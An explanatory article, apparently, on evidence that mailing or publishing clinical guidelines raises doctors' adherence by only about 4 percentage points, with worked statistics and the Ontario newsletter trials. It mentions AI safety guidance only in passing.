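# Why publishing clinical guidelines rarely changes what doctors do, and what this implies for AI safety guidance

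## What is a clinical guideline, and what counts as passive dissemination?

A clinical practice guideline is a set of recommendations for patient care. Medical societies, government agencies and hospitals write guidelines so that doctors and nurses don't have to read and weigh thousands of studies themselves, and so that a patient's treatment depends less on which doctor provides it. The standard definition comes from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, a 2011 report by the Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. Under that definition, a guideline must be based on a systematic review, which finds and appraises all the relevant studies by a stated method, and on an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives.

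For several decades, researchers have measured what doctors do after guidance reaches them, and have mostly found that publishing a guideline does little on its own to change care. The finding now matters for AI safety too, because much of the evidence in that field reaches developers the same way, in published reports that few of them have any duty to follow.

The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026), a section of the association's yearly guideline, shows what a guideline looks like to a doctor. It has more than a dozen numbered recommendations on the eyes alone. Recommendation 12.4 is that people with type 2 diabetes should have a first full eye examination, with the pupils dilated, by an ophthalmologist or optometrist at the time of diagnosis. The evidence for it is graded B, one step below the top grade. The examination is recommended at diagnosis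 because type 2 diabetes can go unnoticed for years, so the retina may already be damaged, and a patient whose sight is in danger may notice nothing. Treatment helps, as in one large trial where laser therapy cut the risk of severe vision loss from 15.9% in untreated eyes to 6.4%.

To follow recommendation 12.4, a doctor only has to refer a newly diagnosed patient, who may see perfectly well, for an eye examination. Most recommendations are less clear-cut. Under 12.5, examinations every one to two years "may be considered" if earlier ones were normal and blood sugar is within the goal range. Two careful doctors could read that and act differently, and an observer would struggle to say which of them had followed it.

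### Diffusion, dissemination and implementation

The American Diabetes Association (2025) released the 2026 edition as a journal supplement, with a phone app, a slide deck and a webcast that carries continuing-education credit. It also announced a pocket chart and an abridged version for primary care. A picture guide for the previous edition, the American Diabetes Association's *Prevent and Slow the Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), reduces the timing of the first examination to a few words for each type of diabetes. The association does all of this work, and cannot tell from it whether a given doctor opened the supplement, remembered 12.4 three months later, or wrote the referral.

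Researchers split the route from evidence to practice into three steps. In *Diffusion of Innovations in Service Organizations*, a review for the UK Department of Health, Greenhalgh, Robert and colleagues (2004) define diffusion as passive spread, dissemination as a planned effort to persuade a target group to adopt something, and implementation as a planned effort to make it normal practice within an organisation. In the eye example, diffusion happens when a doctor comes across a study of early retinal damage in a journal or hears of it from a colleague. Dissemination happens when the association gathers such studies, writes 12.4 and sends it out. Implementation begins when a clinic sets its records system to open a referral form whenever a doctor enters a new diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. Diffusion alone has a narrow reach. The US National Cancer Institute's *Diffusion-Dissemination-Implementation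 Continuum* describes its first recipients as a small, highly motivated group.

"Passive dissemination" is the usual term in research on guidelines, though it looks like a contradiction if dissemination is by definition planned and active. The health-policy researcher Jonathan Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, called broadcasting summarised evidence to doctors "active", in contrast to the older habit of publishing studies and hoping doctors would use them. Five years later, Bero, Grilli and colleagues (1998), in *Closing the gap between research and practice*, called much the same activity passive, giving as examples mailing educational materials and publishing consensus statements in journals. Both descriptions are fair, because the sender is active but leaves the reader alone. Usage is still unsettled, and Kumbargere Nagraj, Lubelwana Hafver and colleagues (2025), in *Dissemination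 strategies of clinical practice guidelines*, complain that people use "dissemination" and "implementation" interchangeably.

The later sense is the useful one here. Passive dissemination means publishing, mailing or emailing guidance and leaving it to readers to use it. An active implementation measure is anything added to publication to get them to use it.

On this definition a journal article, a printed guideline in the post and a PDF on a website all fall on the passive side. So does a good deal of publicity. When an expert panel reported on dementia care in Quebec in 2009, the health ministry put the recommendations on its website and held a press conference, and Vedel, Le Berre and colleagues (2018), in *Shedding light on conditions for the successful passive dissemination of recommendations*, treat that as a plain case of passive dissemination, since nobody tailored the message to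 particular clinics or controlled its delivery. Email belongs there too if everyone gets the same text. In *The effectiveness of generic emails versus a remote knowledge broker*, a trial in Canadian primary care, the generic emails were the passive arm and a person who supported the clinics from a distance was the active one. (The active arm did no better, a warning against treating "active" as another word for "effective".)

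The same channel can be used for both passive and active measures, though. An email telling a doctor that one of her own patients, diagnosed last week, has no eye appointment yet is a reminder, which is an active measure. Other active measures include a report on how many of her new patients had the examination, a visit from a trained colleague to discuss the recommendation, and a payment for each completed referral. Lectures and webcasts are borderline cases. Bero and colleagues list them separately from printed matter, but in the same group of methods with little or no effect.

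### The assumption behind publication

Passive dissemination assumes that doctors are trained, conscientious and want the best for their patients, so they will do what the evidence supports once they learn what it is. This assumption is respectful, costs little to act on, and fits a long tradition of leaving clinical decisions to the clinician.

Lomas argued against the theory in two stages. The older version, in which journals publish studies and practice follows, assumes that doctors seek out research, judge its quality and base their decisions on probabilities. By the early 1990s, surveys had made each assumption hard to believe. Doctors preferred summaries to original studies, and only 30% looked at the methods of the studies they read. *No magic bullets* (Oxman, Thomson and colleagues, 1995) cites a survey in which between a fifth and a half of American primary care practitioners did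 not know of, or did not use, new evidence on six common procedures.

Guidelines were meant to help doctors who lack the time and skill to appraise studies. A credible body would do it for them and send them the result. The American Medical Association had counted more than 1,200 guidelines by 1991, and the list was growing by over 300 a year. But Lomas argued that this approach still assumed that acquiring information changes behaviour and that doctors decide in isolation from the place where they work. Guidelines did seem to inform more doctors and win their approval, but they rarely changed treatment in the evaluations available by then, of which a study of caesarean guidelines in Ontario was one of the best known. Patients, colleagues, hospital rules and fees also influenced treatment decisions, and Lomas remarked that no one understood this better than the drug companies.

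Larger reviews soon reached similar conclusions. Oxman and colleagues gathered 102 trials published between 1970 and 1993 and found that conferences and unsolicited mailings, used alone, did little or nothing. Bero and colleagues then examined 18 systematic reviews and concluded that passive dissemination was generally ineffective "no matter how important the issue or how valid the assessment methods". The six oldest of those reviews met only 20% of the quality criteria that Bero and colleagues applied, and the twelve later ones met 52%. Still, the conclusion gained acceptance, and *A cluster randomized controlled trial comparing three methods of disseminating practice guidelines*, a study of croup in children, described it as already widely accepted.

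Lomas also cautioned that a guideline's failure to change practice indicates a problem only if the recommendation is sound. The guideline's authors may have misjudged the evidence, or a doctor may have read it and correctly decided that it would not help local patients.

### How researchers measure the gap

Adherence is the share of eligible cases in which a clinician does what the guideline recommends. The evidence-practice gap is the difference between the care that evidence supports and the care that patients get. Its usual sign is low adherence to a sound guideline. The Institute of Medicine gathered some of the best-known figures. In a 2003 study, adults in 12 American metropolitan areas received 54.9% of recommended care, ranging from 10.5% for alcohol dependence to 78.7% for cataract. Dutch general practitioners followed ten of their guidelines in 61% of relevant situations. These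 figures depend a good deal on who measures adherence and how. Across 41 studies of mental health guidelines, adherence was 27% in the observational and before-and-after studies and 67% in the controlled trials. The right target is below 100%, because there are good reasons to treat some patients differently.

Every such figure is a fraction, and someone has to choose its numerator and denominator. MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS Measure #117* defines the version that American doctors report to a federal payment programme as the percentage of patients aged 18 to 75 with diabetes who had an eye examination in the measurement period or, if they have no retinal disease, in the twelve months before it. This is close to recommendation 12.4, but it covers all patients with diabetes in that age range, not only the newly diagnosed. A patient who got a referral but never went also counts against the doctor.

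Researchers can measure a mailing's effect by comparing adherence between groups, as in this invented example. Suppose that 40 practices each have 50 patients with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Researchers mail the eye recommendation to 20 practices, chosen at random, and send nothing to the other 20, so each group has 1,000 eligible patients. In the group without the mailing, 500 patients (50%) have the examination, compared with 540 (54%) in the group with it. The absolute risk difference is therefore 4 percentage points, or 0.04. ("Risk" is the usual term in medical statistics and here means only the chance that the recommended thing happens.) For every 1,000 eligible patients, the mailing led to 40 more examinations, or one for every 25 patients, while 460 patients still did not have one.

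The same result looks different in relative terms. Examinations rose by 8%, from 500 to 540, and missed examinations fell by 8%, from 500 to 460. If only 100 patients in the comparison group had been examined, a gain of 40 would have been a relative rise of 40%. The distinction matters when reading the older literature. Oxman and colleagues reported that the more successful measures cut inappropriate care by 20% to 50% in relative terms. If half of all patients were missing out at the start, a 20% cut would be a gain of 10 percentage points.

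None of this measures patients' health. Forty more eye examinations will improve the sight of fewer than forty patients, because most of those examined will have nothing that needs treatment. Reviewers therefore report what clinicians did separately from how patients fared.

The invented study is a **cluster randomised trial**, in which researchers randomly assign whole practices, hospitals or areas rather than individual patients. They use this design because a doctor who has read a guideline cannot forget it when treating patients in the comparison group, and because colleagues in the same building talk to each other. Patients of the same practice tend to get similar care, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 patients from 50 practices. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per practice and ρ measures how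 alike they are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 3.45, so each group of 1,000 provides about as much information as 290 independent patients. The 4-point gain then has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

A single trial of ordinary size can easily miss a real effect of 4 points, so "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". The opposite error also occurs. Bero and colleagues found that many early studies randomised practices or professionals but analysed the results patient by patient, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. This flaw may have made the evidence for some active measures look stronger than it was, but it cannot explain why mailings so often appeared to have no effect.

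Often there is no comparison group, because a national guideline reaches every doctor in the same week. Researchers then use an **interrupted time series**. They collect the monthly rate of eye examinations for a year or more before and after publication, extend the earlier trend forward, and check whether the later rates depart from it, either in a jump or in a change of slope. They need the trend because a rate that was already climbing would have a higher average afterwards even without the guideline. If insurers began to pay for retinal photographs in the same month, however, researchers could not separate that effect from the guideline's. *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, an international network that specialises in systematic reviews, drew on 50 studies of this kind and 32 randomised trials. It rated the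 time series evidence as very uncertain, and noted that in most of those studies researchers had analysed old data without stating in advance what effect they expected.

Reviewers who pool such studies combine trials of different drugs, tests and referrals, and one very large effect could dominate an ordinary average. So they often report the **median**, the middle value when the effects are ranked, with its **interquartile range**, which spans the middle half. Suppose seven trials find effects of −1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 20 points. The mean is 6, pulled up by the last trial, while the median is 4 and the interquartile range runs from 1 to 9. Cochrane reports the same median and interquartile range for printed materials. The range shows how much the studies differ from one another and is not a margin of error around the median. The median also gives a trial of ten practices the same weight as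 a trial of five hundred.

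## How much does sending or publishing guidance change practice?

The best available estimate is that sending or publishing guidance raises adherence by about 4 percentage points. It comes from Cochrane's 2020 review of printed educational materials, which is the researchers' term for guidelines, articles, letters and leaflets distributed passively to clinicians. The review included 84 studies, found in searches up to February 2019. All but two compared sending the materials with doing nothing, so the review is direct evidence of what publication achieves by itself.

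### The 2020 Cochrane review

The 4 points come from the randomised trials with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient got a certain drug. In the median trial, clinicians who received the materials followed the recommendation in 4 more cases per hundred than clinicians who received nothing. The difference was between 1 and 9 points in the middle half of the trials, which together covered 3,963 professionals. Cochrane grades this evidence as moderate certainty, the second-highest of four grades, meaning that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be quite different. Half of the 32 randomised trials in the review were at risk of selection bias, meaning that the method of assignment could have allowed the groups to differ from the start.

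For patients' health, the median difference was 2 points (interquartile range −0.5 to 9), again with moderate certainty. Cochrane interprets this as probably little or no difference, although the reviewers write at the end of the abstract that the materials may slightly improve health. As with the eye examinations, it is unsurprising that health changed less than practice.

Some trials recorded quantities instead, such as the number of X-rays a practice ordered. To combine these, the reviewers divided the difference between the groups by the spread among individuals, which gives a standardised mean difference. The median effect on practice was small, at 0.11, with an interquartile range of −0.16 to 0.52. Cochrane rates this result as very low certainty and does not count it as confirming the 4 points.

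The interrupted time series outnumber the trials but add little. The reviewers could use 35 of the 50 to estimate effects on practice and 8 to estimate effects on health. They converted each series to monthly figures, fitted one line to the months before publication and another to the months after, and calculated the change in slope. A slope in X-ray requests cannot be averaged with a slope in prescriptions, so they divided each change by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain it is. The median change for practice was 0.69 standard errors. Researchers usually want about 2 before they treat a change as more than chance, so the typical series, taken alone, falls well short. These scores also can't be converted back into percentage points, because a tiny change in a huge dataset and a large change in a small one can produce the same score.

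Using old data is a further weakness, because researchers may well pick a guideline whose release coincided with a visible change in practice, which would make the guideline look more effective than it was. Many of the researchers also did not account for the possibility that practice was already changing.

### A median of medians

To get the 4-point figure, the reviewers took the median effect across the outcomes within each trial, and then the median of those figures across trials. Suppose a letter urges doctors to prescribe a certain blood-pressure drug, and in a trial of the letter, prescriptions of the drug rise by 12 points, blood-pressure checks by 2 and referrals by 1. The trial enters the final calculation as a 2, even though the letter was meant only to increase prescriptions.

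Something similar seems to have happened in the 2012 edition of the review, *Printed educational materials*, where seven trials supplied 54 outcomes. Its abstract gives a median of 2 points and a range of 0 to 11. SUPPORT Summaries' *What are the effects of printed educational materials on professional practice* (2016), a digest of the same review for readers in low-income countries, gives the same median but a range of −6 to +29. Most likely, the wider range covers individual outcomes and the narrower one covers the median outcome of each trial. If so, one of the 54 outcomes rose by 29 points but barely affected the overall median.

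Cochrane's median also gives every trial equal weight, regardless of size. Its result for patients' health draws on 935,015 patients. A separate review of primary care, *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials on primary care physician* (Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues, 2015), had 935,252 patients in its main analysis of health outcomes, and all but 1,463 of them came from one Canadian trial of an educational toolkit. The totals are so close that the same trial almost certainly supplies most of Cochrane's patients too. The 2015 review weighted trials by their precision, so the toolkit trial took practically all the weight, and the review found no difference at all. In a median, that trial would count for no more than the smallest trial in the same pool, which had eight doctors.

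Neither method is clearly better. The weighted average mostly reflects the effect of one toolkit in Canada. The median describes the typical trial, but it gives small or badly run trials the same weight as any other. It is a reasonable summary when trials measure outcomes as different as X-ray requests and advice on smoking, as long as nobody mistakes it for the average effect on patients.

Two further gaps in the evidence affect how to interpret the 4 points. Cochrane classified the materials by source, content, format and channel to learn why one document might have a 9-point effect and another a 1-point effect, but it did not have enough data to tell. Grudniewicz and colleagues also found that most researchers did not know whether doctors had received and read the material. The trials therefore measure the effect of sending a document, and the effect of reading one could be much larger.

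### Why the verdict kept changing

Cochrane's first review of the subject appeared in 1997. The conclusions since then have gone back and forth.

| Year | Evidence on practice | Result | Reviewers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9 studies of materials against nothing | No average possible | Small effect, of uncertain clinical significance |
| 2008 | 6 randomised trials | Median gain of 4.3 points | May be beneficial |
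| 2012 | 7 randomised trials | Median gain of 2 points | May have a small benefit |
| 2015 (primary care only) | 9 pooled studies | Relative risk of 0.99 | Not effective |
| 2020 | Randomised trials covering 3,963 professionals | Median gain of 4 points | Probably improves practice |

Freemantle, Harvey and colleagues' 1997 review, *Printed educational materials*, found eleven studies, nine of which compared materials with nothing. Poor reporting and faulty analysis made it impractical to average the results. The estimated changes in practice ran from −3% to 243%. Two of the 14 estimates of professional behaviour were statistically significant, though it is unclear from the abstract whether the 14 include tests of added measures such as visits. The reviewers called their conclusions tentative. Bero and colleagues used the blunter word "ineffective" a year later, in a paper whose first two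 authors had also worked on the 1997 review.

Counting significant results is a poor way to combine small trials. In an invented example, eight trials of a mailed guideline are each as large as the 40-practice trial in the previous section, so each has a margin of error of about 8 points. They find gains of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 7 points. No gain exceeds its margin of error, so a reviewer who counts significant results would report that the guideline failed in all eight trials. Yet every trial found a gain, and the median was 4 points. Averaging eight equal trials divides the margin of error by the square root of eight, to about 2.8 points, so the average gain, also 4 points, is statistically significant.

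The method can also overstate an effect. If eight very large trials each found a gain of half a point, with a margin of error of 0.3, the count would be eight successes for a guideline that barely changed practice. Cochrane now rejects the method in its own handbook, where McKenzie and Brennan (2019) call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable" in the chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*.

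Counting trials by whether they found an effect would misclassify an Italian trial, *Implementing a guideline for the treatment of type 2 diabetics* (2007). The researchers compared passive dissemination with usual care on three measures and got odds ratios of 0.93, 0.93 and 1.11, where 1 means no difference. They concluded that the guideline had no effect, but the confidence interval for the first ratio ran from 0.67 to 1.30. If half the patients would have had the recommended tests anyway, that range is compatible with anything from a fall of 10 percentage points to a rise of 6. The trial was therefore too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a gain of 4 points.

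By 2008 there were barely enough usable trials to calculate a median. *Printed educational materials* (2008) included six, with effects ranging from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 9.6. For patient outcomes, three studies gave a median of −4.3 points, but few people took this as evidence that guidelines harm patients. For 2012 the reviewers rewrote their search strategy and found seven trials. With so few trials, one or two new ones can move the median by several points. *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?* (Grimshaw and Eccles, 2004) had put the median at 8.1 points, based on just four trials. The fall to 2 points and the return to 4 therefore don't show that doctors became less responsive to guidelines and then more responsive again.

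The 2015 review by Grudniewicz and colleagues is harder to dismiss, and it is the best evidence that sending guidance to family doctors has no effect. It pooled nine studies of what primary care doctors did, covering almost 3.3 million patients, and found a relative risk of 0.99, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.01. If adherence was 50% without the materials, the interval implies that adherence with them was between 48.5% and 50.5%, which excludes a gain of 4 points.

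Their other results are much less clear. In studies that measured quantities per doctor, the estimated effect favoured the materials by 0.35 on the standardised scale, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.76. Grudniewicz and colleagues treated that, too, as showing no effect, while conceding that they may have had too few studies to detect small differences. For 14 studies that they could not pool, they counted outcomes instead and found that 14 of 71 had improved significantly. They stressed the majority that had not. But if the materials had no effect, chance would produce only about two significant improvements among 71 outcomes. The excess is weaker evidence than it looks, because outcomes from the same trial tend to be correlated and four of the 14 improvements came from one trial on chest X-rays.

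Different weighting probably explains much of the disagreement between the two reviews. Grudniewicz and colleagues used a precision-weighted average, which gives larger trials more influence, whereas Cochrane used a median, which does not. Grudniewicz and colleagues suggested that Cochrane's gains came from specialists, who may respond differently from family doctors. The two reviews do cover largely different research, since only 11 of the 40 studies in the Grudniewicz review were in Cochrane's 2012 edition. But SUPPORT Summaries describe the trials behind the 2012 figure as mostly set in general practice, which makes the specialist theory doubtful. Grudniewicz and colleagues also suspected that Cochrane's use of several outcomes per trial had inflated the result, but it is unclear why taking a median would raise the figure rather than lower it.

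Some of the reversals are only differences in wording. The 2008 reviewers saw a possible benefit in 4.3 points, while SUPPORT Summaries (2009) said that printed materials "may lead to little or no difference in professional performance". In 2020, Cochrane's reviewers called a slightly lower figure a probable improvement. Reviewers called a 2-point gain in practice a small benefit in 2012, but called a 2-point gain in health little or no difference in 2020. They have no agreed threshold between a small effect and none, so each group has had to choose its own words.

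The choice has lasting effects because later authors tend to repeat the verdict without the number. *'It depends'* (2024), an overview of 86 systematic reviews, cites Grudniewicz and colleagues in its section on educational strategies for the finding that printed materials are not effective. Cochrane had reported a probable improvement four years earlier.

### Is a gain of 4 points worth having?

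Sending or publishing guidance barely changes what an individual doctor does. If a recommendation applies to 20 of her patients, she would on average treat fewer than one of them differently, which is too small a change for her or anyone checking her records to notice.

The sum looks better for a health system. If a ministry posts a guideline to 10,000 such doctors at $2 each, it spends $20,000. At 4 points, 8,000 more patients get the recommended care, at $2.50 a patient. At 1 point, the bottom of the interquartile range, the price is $10 a patient, which is still very little if the treatment prevents strokes or blindness. Grimshaw and Eccles argue more generally that effects that seem modest in a trial are likely to matter clinically across a population, though they were referring to a median gain of about 10 points over all kinds of measures. Howie, Klar and colleagues (2021), in *Printed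 educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence*, trace the same reasoning through the literature. Reviewers in 2004 advised keeping printed materials because they cost little and many health systems have no money for anything else. Reviewers in 2020 called the gains modest "but potentially important".

The argument depends on letters being cheap, which researchers have mostly assumed. In 1997, Freemantle and colleagues found no full economic analysis. Grimshaw and Eccles found that fewer than a third of 235 studies of guideline dissemination and implementation gave any data on resources. Three of the 40 studies in the 2015 review examined costs. Two of them looked at the cost of a more active measure rather than the printed material. The third looked at the cost of the guideline itself and found no significant saving on prescriptions.

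Doctors' time also costs more than the postage. If each of the 10,000 doctors spends ten minutes on the guideline, that comes to almost 1,700 hours. At $100 an hour, the reading costs about eight times as much as the posting and brings the cost of each additional patient to more than $20. That may still be good value, but it is no longer negligible, and doctors receive other guidelines too. In 2023 alone, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issued 48 new guidelines and revised 28 others. Of the 45 studies in Cochrane's 2012 edition, 36 tested a single document, so we can't tell from them whether the gain per document would hold up if every agency posted its guidelines to doctors because postage is cheap.

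Given the 4-point figure, an organisation that has already written a sound guideline and has no budget left should send it out, but one that needs most patients to receive the treatment would be unwise to rely on sending out a guideline.

### Do digital channels do better?

Most clinical guidance now reaches doctors on a screen, but there is little research on whether this helps. Cochrane's 2020 review includes two studies that compared a paper document with a computerised version. In the randomised one, with 139 professionals, the computer group did 2 points worse, with an interquartile range from −3 to 0. Cochrane rates this evidence as low certainty and concludes that the format may make little or no difference. The other study had 32 participants. The evidence is probably older than the review's date suggests, because the only such comparison in the 2012 edition used a CD-ROM.

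Putting a guideline on a website relies on doctors to look it up, a problem that Leong, Kallis and colleagues (2025) describe in *How are generalist doctors made aware, on an ongoing basis*. A doctor looks something up when she knows she is unsure. If she learned the old treatment and has not heard that the advice has changed, she has no reason to search. Somebody has to tell her, and keep telling her as guidelines in a dozen specialties change.

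Leong and colleagues searched for studies of how generalist doctors get these ongoing updates. They excluded one-off campaigns for a single guideline, which rules out much of the research Cochrane reviewed. They kept 14 of more than 10,000 papers published since 2004 and found no clear evidence that any channel works.

Only three of the 14 were randomised trials. All three tested something more active, such as visits or workshops, and used ordinary dissemination as the comparison, so they could not measure what ordinary dissemination achieves. Most of the others had no comparison group of doctors. A project in India texted key points from tuberculosis guidelines every month, but the researchers published no results. An American alert service for handheld computers had 16 respondents, eight of whom found it at least somewhat useful for keeping up to date. In a Dutch study of preventive care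 for children, researchers tracked awareness of three guidelines over time. Awareness rose for one, fell for another and stayed the same for the third.

Six of the studies relied on doctors' reports about themselves, and a study of 34 trainee family doctors in Canada suggests that such reports can be misleading. After receiving paper copies of guidelines on blood pressure and cholesterol, the trainees felt more familiar with the guidelines, but a test of their knowledge showed no change.

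None of the 14 studies tested email, which Leong and colleagues rightly find odd. They began their search in 2004 because that was when the National Health Service introduced its own email addresses, which made it possible to write to every NHS doctor at almost no cost. NICE has an email alert service that doctors can join, but the reviewers found no study of its effect. The Canadian trial of generic emails compared them with a knowledge broker, so it can't show whether they work better than sending nothing. Some evidence suggests that alerts by email or app make doctors more aware of new research papers, but it is unknown whether they do the same for guidelines or change treatment.

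Better presentation has not made an obvious difference so far. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results of non-commercial randomised clinical trials* (South, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reviewed attempts to bring research results, rather than guidelines, to health professionals and policymakers. Five of its 20 studies tested shorter or clearer formats for systematic reviews, such as a one-page table of the main findings. They measured outcomes such as understanding straight after reading, and found no consistent benefit. Another five studies looked at researchers who had repackaged their own results for professional readers, but all five studies had a notable risk of bias.

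Face-to-face outreach, in which a trained person meets clinicians to discuss the findings, did best. South and colleagues rate the evidence that it changes practice as moderate certainty. They also based this rating on a count of results, but they counted the direction of each result and ignored its statistical significance. All five results with a clear direction favoured outreach. If outreach had no effect, each result would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would favour outreach about 3% of the time (1 in 32).

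This count is fairer than the one in 1997, because a small trial with a real but uncertain gain still counts as a gain. But it doesn't measure the size of the gains, and it leaves out any study without a clear direction. For that reason it excludes a Swedish trial, one of only two at low risk of bias, in which doctors who received outreach with motivational interviewing prescribed no better than doctors who received the drug information alone.

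## What happened when guidance was mailed to doctors at random?

In 2005, researchers in Ontario used three issues of a medical newsletter to test whether printed guidance changes what family doctors do. Each trial covered between 4,500 and 5,100 doctors. None detected an effect, and the trials were precise enough to rule out a gain of 4 percentage points. A later Ontario trial of a box of materials from the Canadian Diabetes Association also found no benefit. In an older trial in British Columbia, however, a series of letters did change prescribing.

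In *Printed educational messages fail to increase use of thiazides as first-line medication*, Zwarenstein, Grimshaw and colleagues (2016) say they ran their Ontario trial mainly because Grimshaw and Eccles had reported a median gain of 8.1 points from mailed guidelines. Even a smaller gain would have been well worth the price of a letter to each doctor. In *Printed educational messages aimed at family practitioners fail to increase retinal screening*, Zwarenstein, Shiller and colleagues (2014) estimated that raising eye screening by 5 points would save over 100 Ontarians a year from blindness.

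### Three issues of a newsletter

The newsletter, *informed*, was a free research digest that the Institute for Clinical Evaluative Sciences in Toronto mailed to nearly 15,000 health care providers. The researchers looked for topics where care fell well short of the guidelines, the disorder was common, cost was not a barrier, and routine records would show any change. They chose drugs for people with diabetes (the January issue), eye screening for people with diabetes (April), and the first drug prescribed for high blood pressure (July).

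For each topic, the researchers randomised about 4,200 practices with about 5,200 doctors in total, counting doctors at the same address as one practice. Every doctor received the newsletter. Some also got an "outsert", a postcard-sized card stapled to the front page, an "insert", a two-page article that looked like the rest of the issue, or both. The control group got only the newsletter, so the trials isolate the effect of the added message. The doctors did not know that they were in a trial.

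The card gave doctors short instructions. The article gave the background, a summary of the guideline and references, without the instructions. In the diabetes trial, the card recommended at least two blood-pressure drugs, including an ACE inhibitor, and a cholesterol-lowering drug. The eye-screening messages reminded doctors that screening helps prevent vision loss and that provincial insurance pays for it. Half of the doctors who got the eye-screening card also got a pad of reminder slips to hand to patients.

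For high blood pressure, the researchers recommended thiazides, diuretics that work at least as well as the alternatives and cost less. They also used this trial to compare two versions of a card. Clinicians and a communications expert wrote a 40-word version inviting doctors to take "a new look" at thiazides. Health psychologists and implementation researchers wrote an 85-word version using the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people act on their intentions, and that intentions depend on people's attitudes, what they think others expect and their sense of control. They told doctors that they could "feel good" about giving patients the most effective treatment, and ended by asking whether they would routinely prescribe thiazides.

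### What the records showed

Ontario has a single public insurer, which pays for visits to family doctors, eye examinations for people with diabetes, and most prescriptions for people aged 65 and over. The researchers linked these payment records to see which patients had visited a doctor in the trial and what examination or prescription followed. They didn't have to recruit patients or question doctors, and they lost track of hardly anyone. But they couldn't tell from the records whether a doctor had opened the envelope, or had advised an examination that the patient then skipped.

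| Issue | Doctors | Patients | What counted as success | Newsletter only | With added messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: diabetes drugs | 4,957 | 185,454 | A new drug or a higher dose within a year | 46.4% | 45.5% to 46.2% |
| April: eye screening | 5,048 | 179,833 | An eye examination within 90 days of a visit | 31.6% | 31.2% to 32.8% |
| July: high blood pressure | 4,504 | 23,508 | A thiazide as the only first drug | 27.6% | 26.8% to 28.3% |

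In the diabetes trial, Howie and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.01 for the card (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.04) and 0.99 for the article (0.96 to 1.02). With a starting rate of 46%, those intervals range from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 1 percentage point.

The eye-screening result was almost as precise. For doctors who got the card, the article and the reminder pad, the interval ran from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 1.1. The small apparent gain among doctors who got only the card, at 32.8%, disappears after allowing for clustering, with odds ratios between 0.98 and 1.00. The thiazide trial had fewer patients and was less precise. Its widest interval, for the article combined with the psychologists' card, ran from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.5. Zwarenstein and colleagues found no difference between the two cards.

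These results are therefore much stronger evidence than the usual finding of "no significant difference", and they should have lowered the pooled estimates. Howie and colleagues write that the eye-screening and thiazide trials influenced Cochrane's 2020 conclusions. But it is unclear how they contributed to the 4-point median, because the trials behind that figure covered 3,963 professionals in total, fewer than either Ontario trial alone.

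The outcomes measured adherence imperfectly. In the eye trial, the researchers excluded patients who had an eye examination in the previous nine months, which removed two-thirds of those who visited a trial doctor. Canadian guidelines at the time called for an examination every two years in type 2 diabetes. So a patient last examined a year earlier counted as a failure if no new examination followed, even though none was due. In the diabetes trial, a patient who already took the right drugs at the right doses needed no change but still counted as a failure. Such patients can make a real effect look smaller, but they cannot create a false one, because randomisation spreads them evenly across the groups.

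It is also possible that few doctors read the messages. In a 1997 telephone survey of 500 Ontario doctors, 71% remembered receiving the newsletter, and 53% of those read most or all issues, so about 38% were regular readers. If only they saw the eye-screening message, and its true effect was at the top of the interval, 1.1 points, the gain among readers would be about 3 points. This figure is rough because readership may have fallen by 2005, as Howie and colleagues point out. A survey of doctors in the eye trial suggests a different reason for the failure. Grimshaw, Presseau and colleagues (2014), in *Looking inside the black box*, found that most doctors already firmly intended to refer patients, and that the mailing did not change their intentions.

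It is debatable how widely these results apply. *Pragmatic trials and implementation science*, a critique of this kind of research, uses the eye-screening trial to examine whether such findings hold generally or only in the case studied. The three trials tested different kinds of decision, which supports applying the results more widely. But they used the same newsletter in the same province and year, with mostly the same doctors, so they are closer to one thorough test of a newsletter than to three independent tests of printed guidance.

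### Why 185,454 patients count as 92,000

The diabetes trial gives real numbers for the clustering correction. Its 185,454 patients belonged to 4,118 practices, or about 45 per practice. Howie and colleagues put the intracluster correlation, ρ, at 0.023, which means that patients of the same practice were only slightly more alike than patients of different practices. The divisor is

1 + (45 − 1) × 0.023 ≈ 2.01

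and the trial therefore carried about as much information as 92,000 independent patients. The margin of error grows by the square root of 2.01, or about 1.4. When researchers compare half of the patients with the other half, it rises from about 0.45 to 0.64 points, which hardly matters.

The same correction can reverse the conclusion of a small trial. In an invented trial of 20 practices with 45 patients each, half the practices receive a guideline. Adherence is 50% in the control group and 57% in the guideline group. A researcher who treats the 900 patients as independent gets a margin of error of 6.5 points and reports a significant gain of 7 points. Dividing the sample size by the same 2.01 widens the margin to 9.3 points, so the gain could easily be luck.

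If the guideline had no effect, a researcher who ignored the clustering would still find a significant difference about one time in six, instead of the intended one in twenty. The error rate would be the same in a large trial, but a false gain there might be half a point, too small for anyone to build a programme on. In the 20-practice trial, a chance difference must reach about 6.5 points to look significant, so every false positive looks like a worthwhile gain, and journals and reviewers may well accept it as one.

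The correlation also depends on the decision. In the thiazide trial it was 0.18, eight times as high as in the diabetes trial, presumably because each doctor has a usual first drug for high blood pressure. That trial had only about six patients per practice, yet its divisor was also close to 2. With 45 patients per practice, the divisor would have been about 9, and a researcher who ignored clustering would have found a statistically significant effect about half the time even if the letter had no effect.

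### The diabetes toolkit

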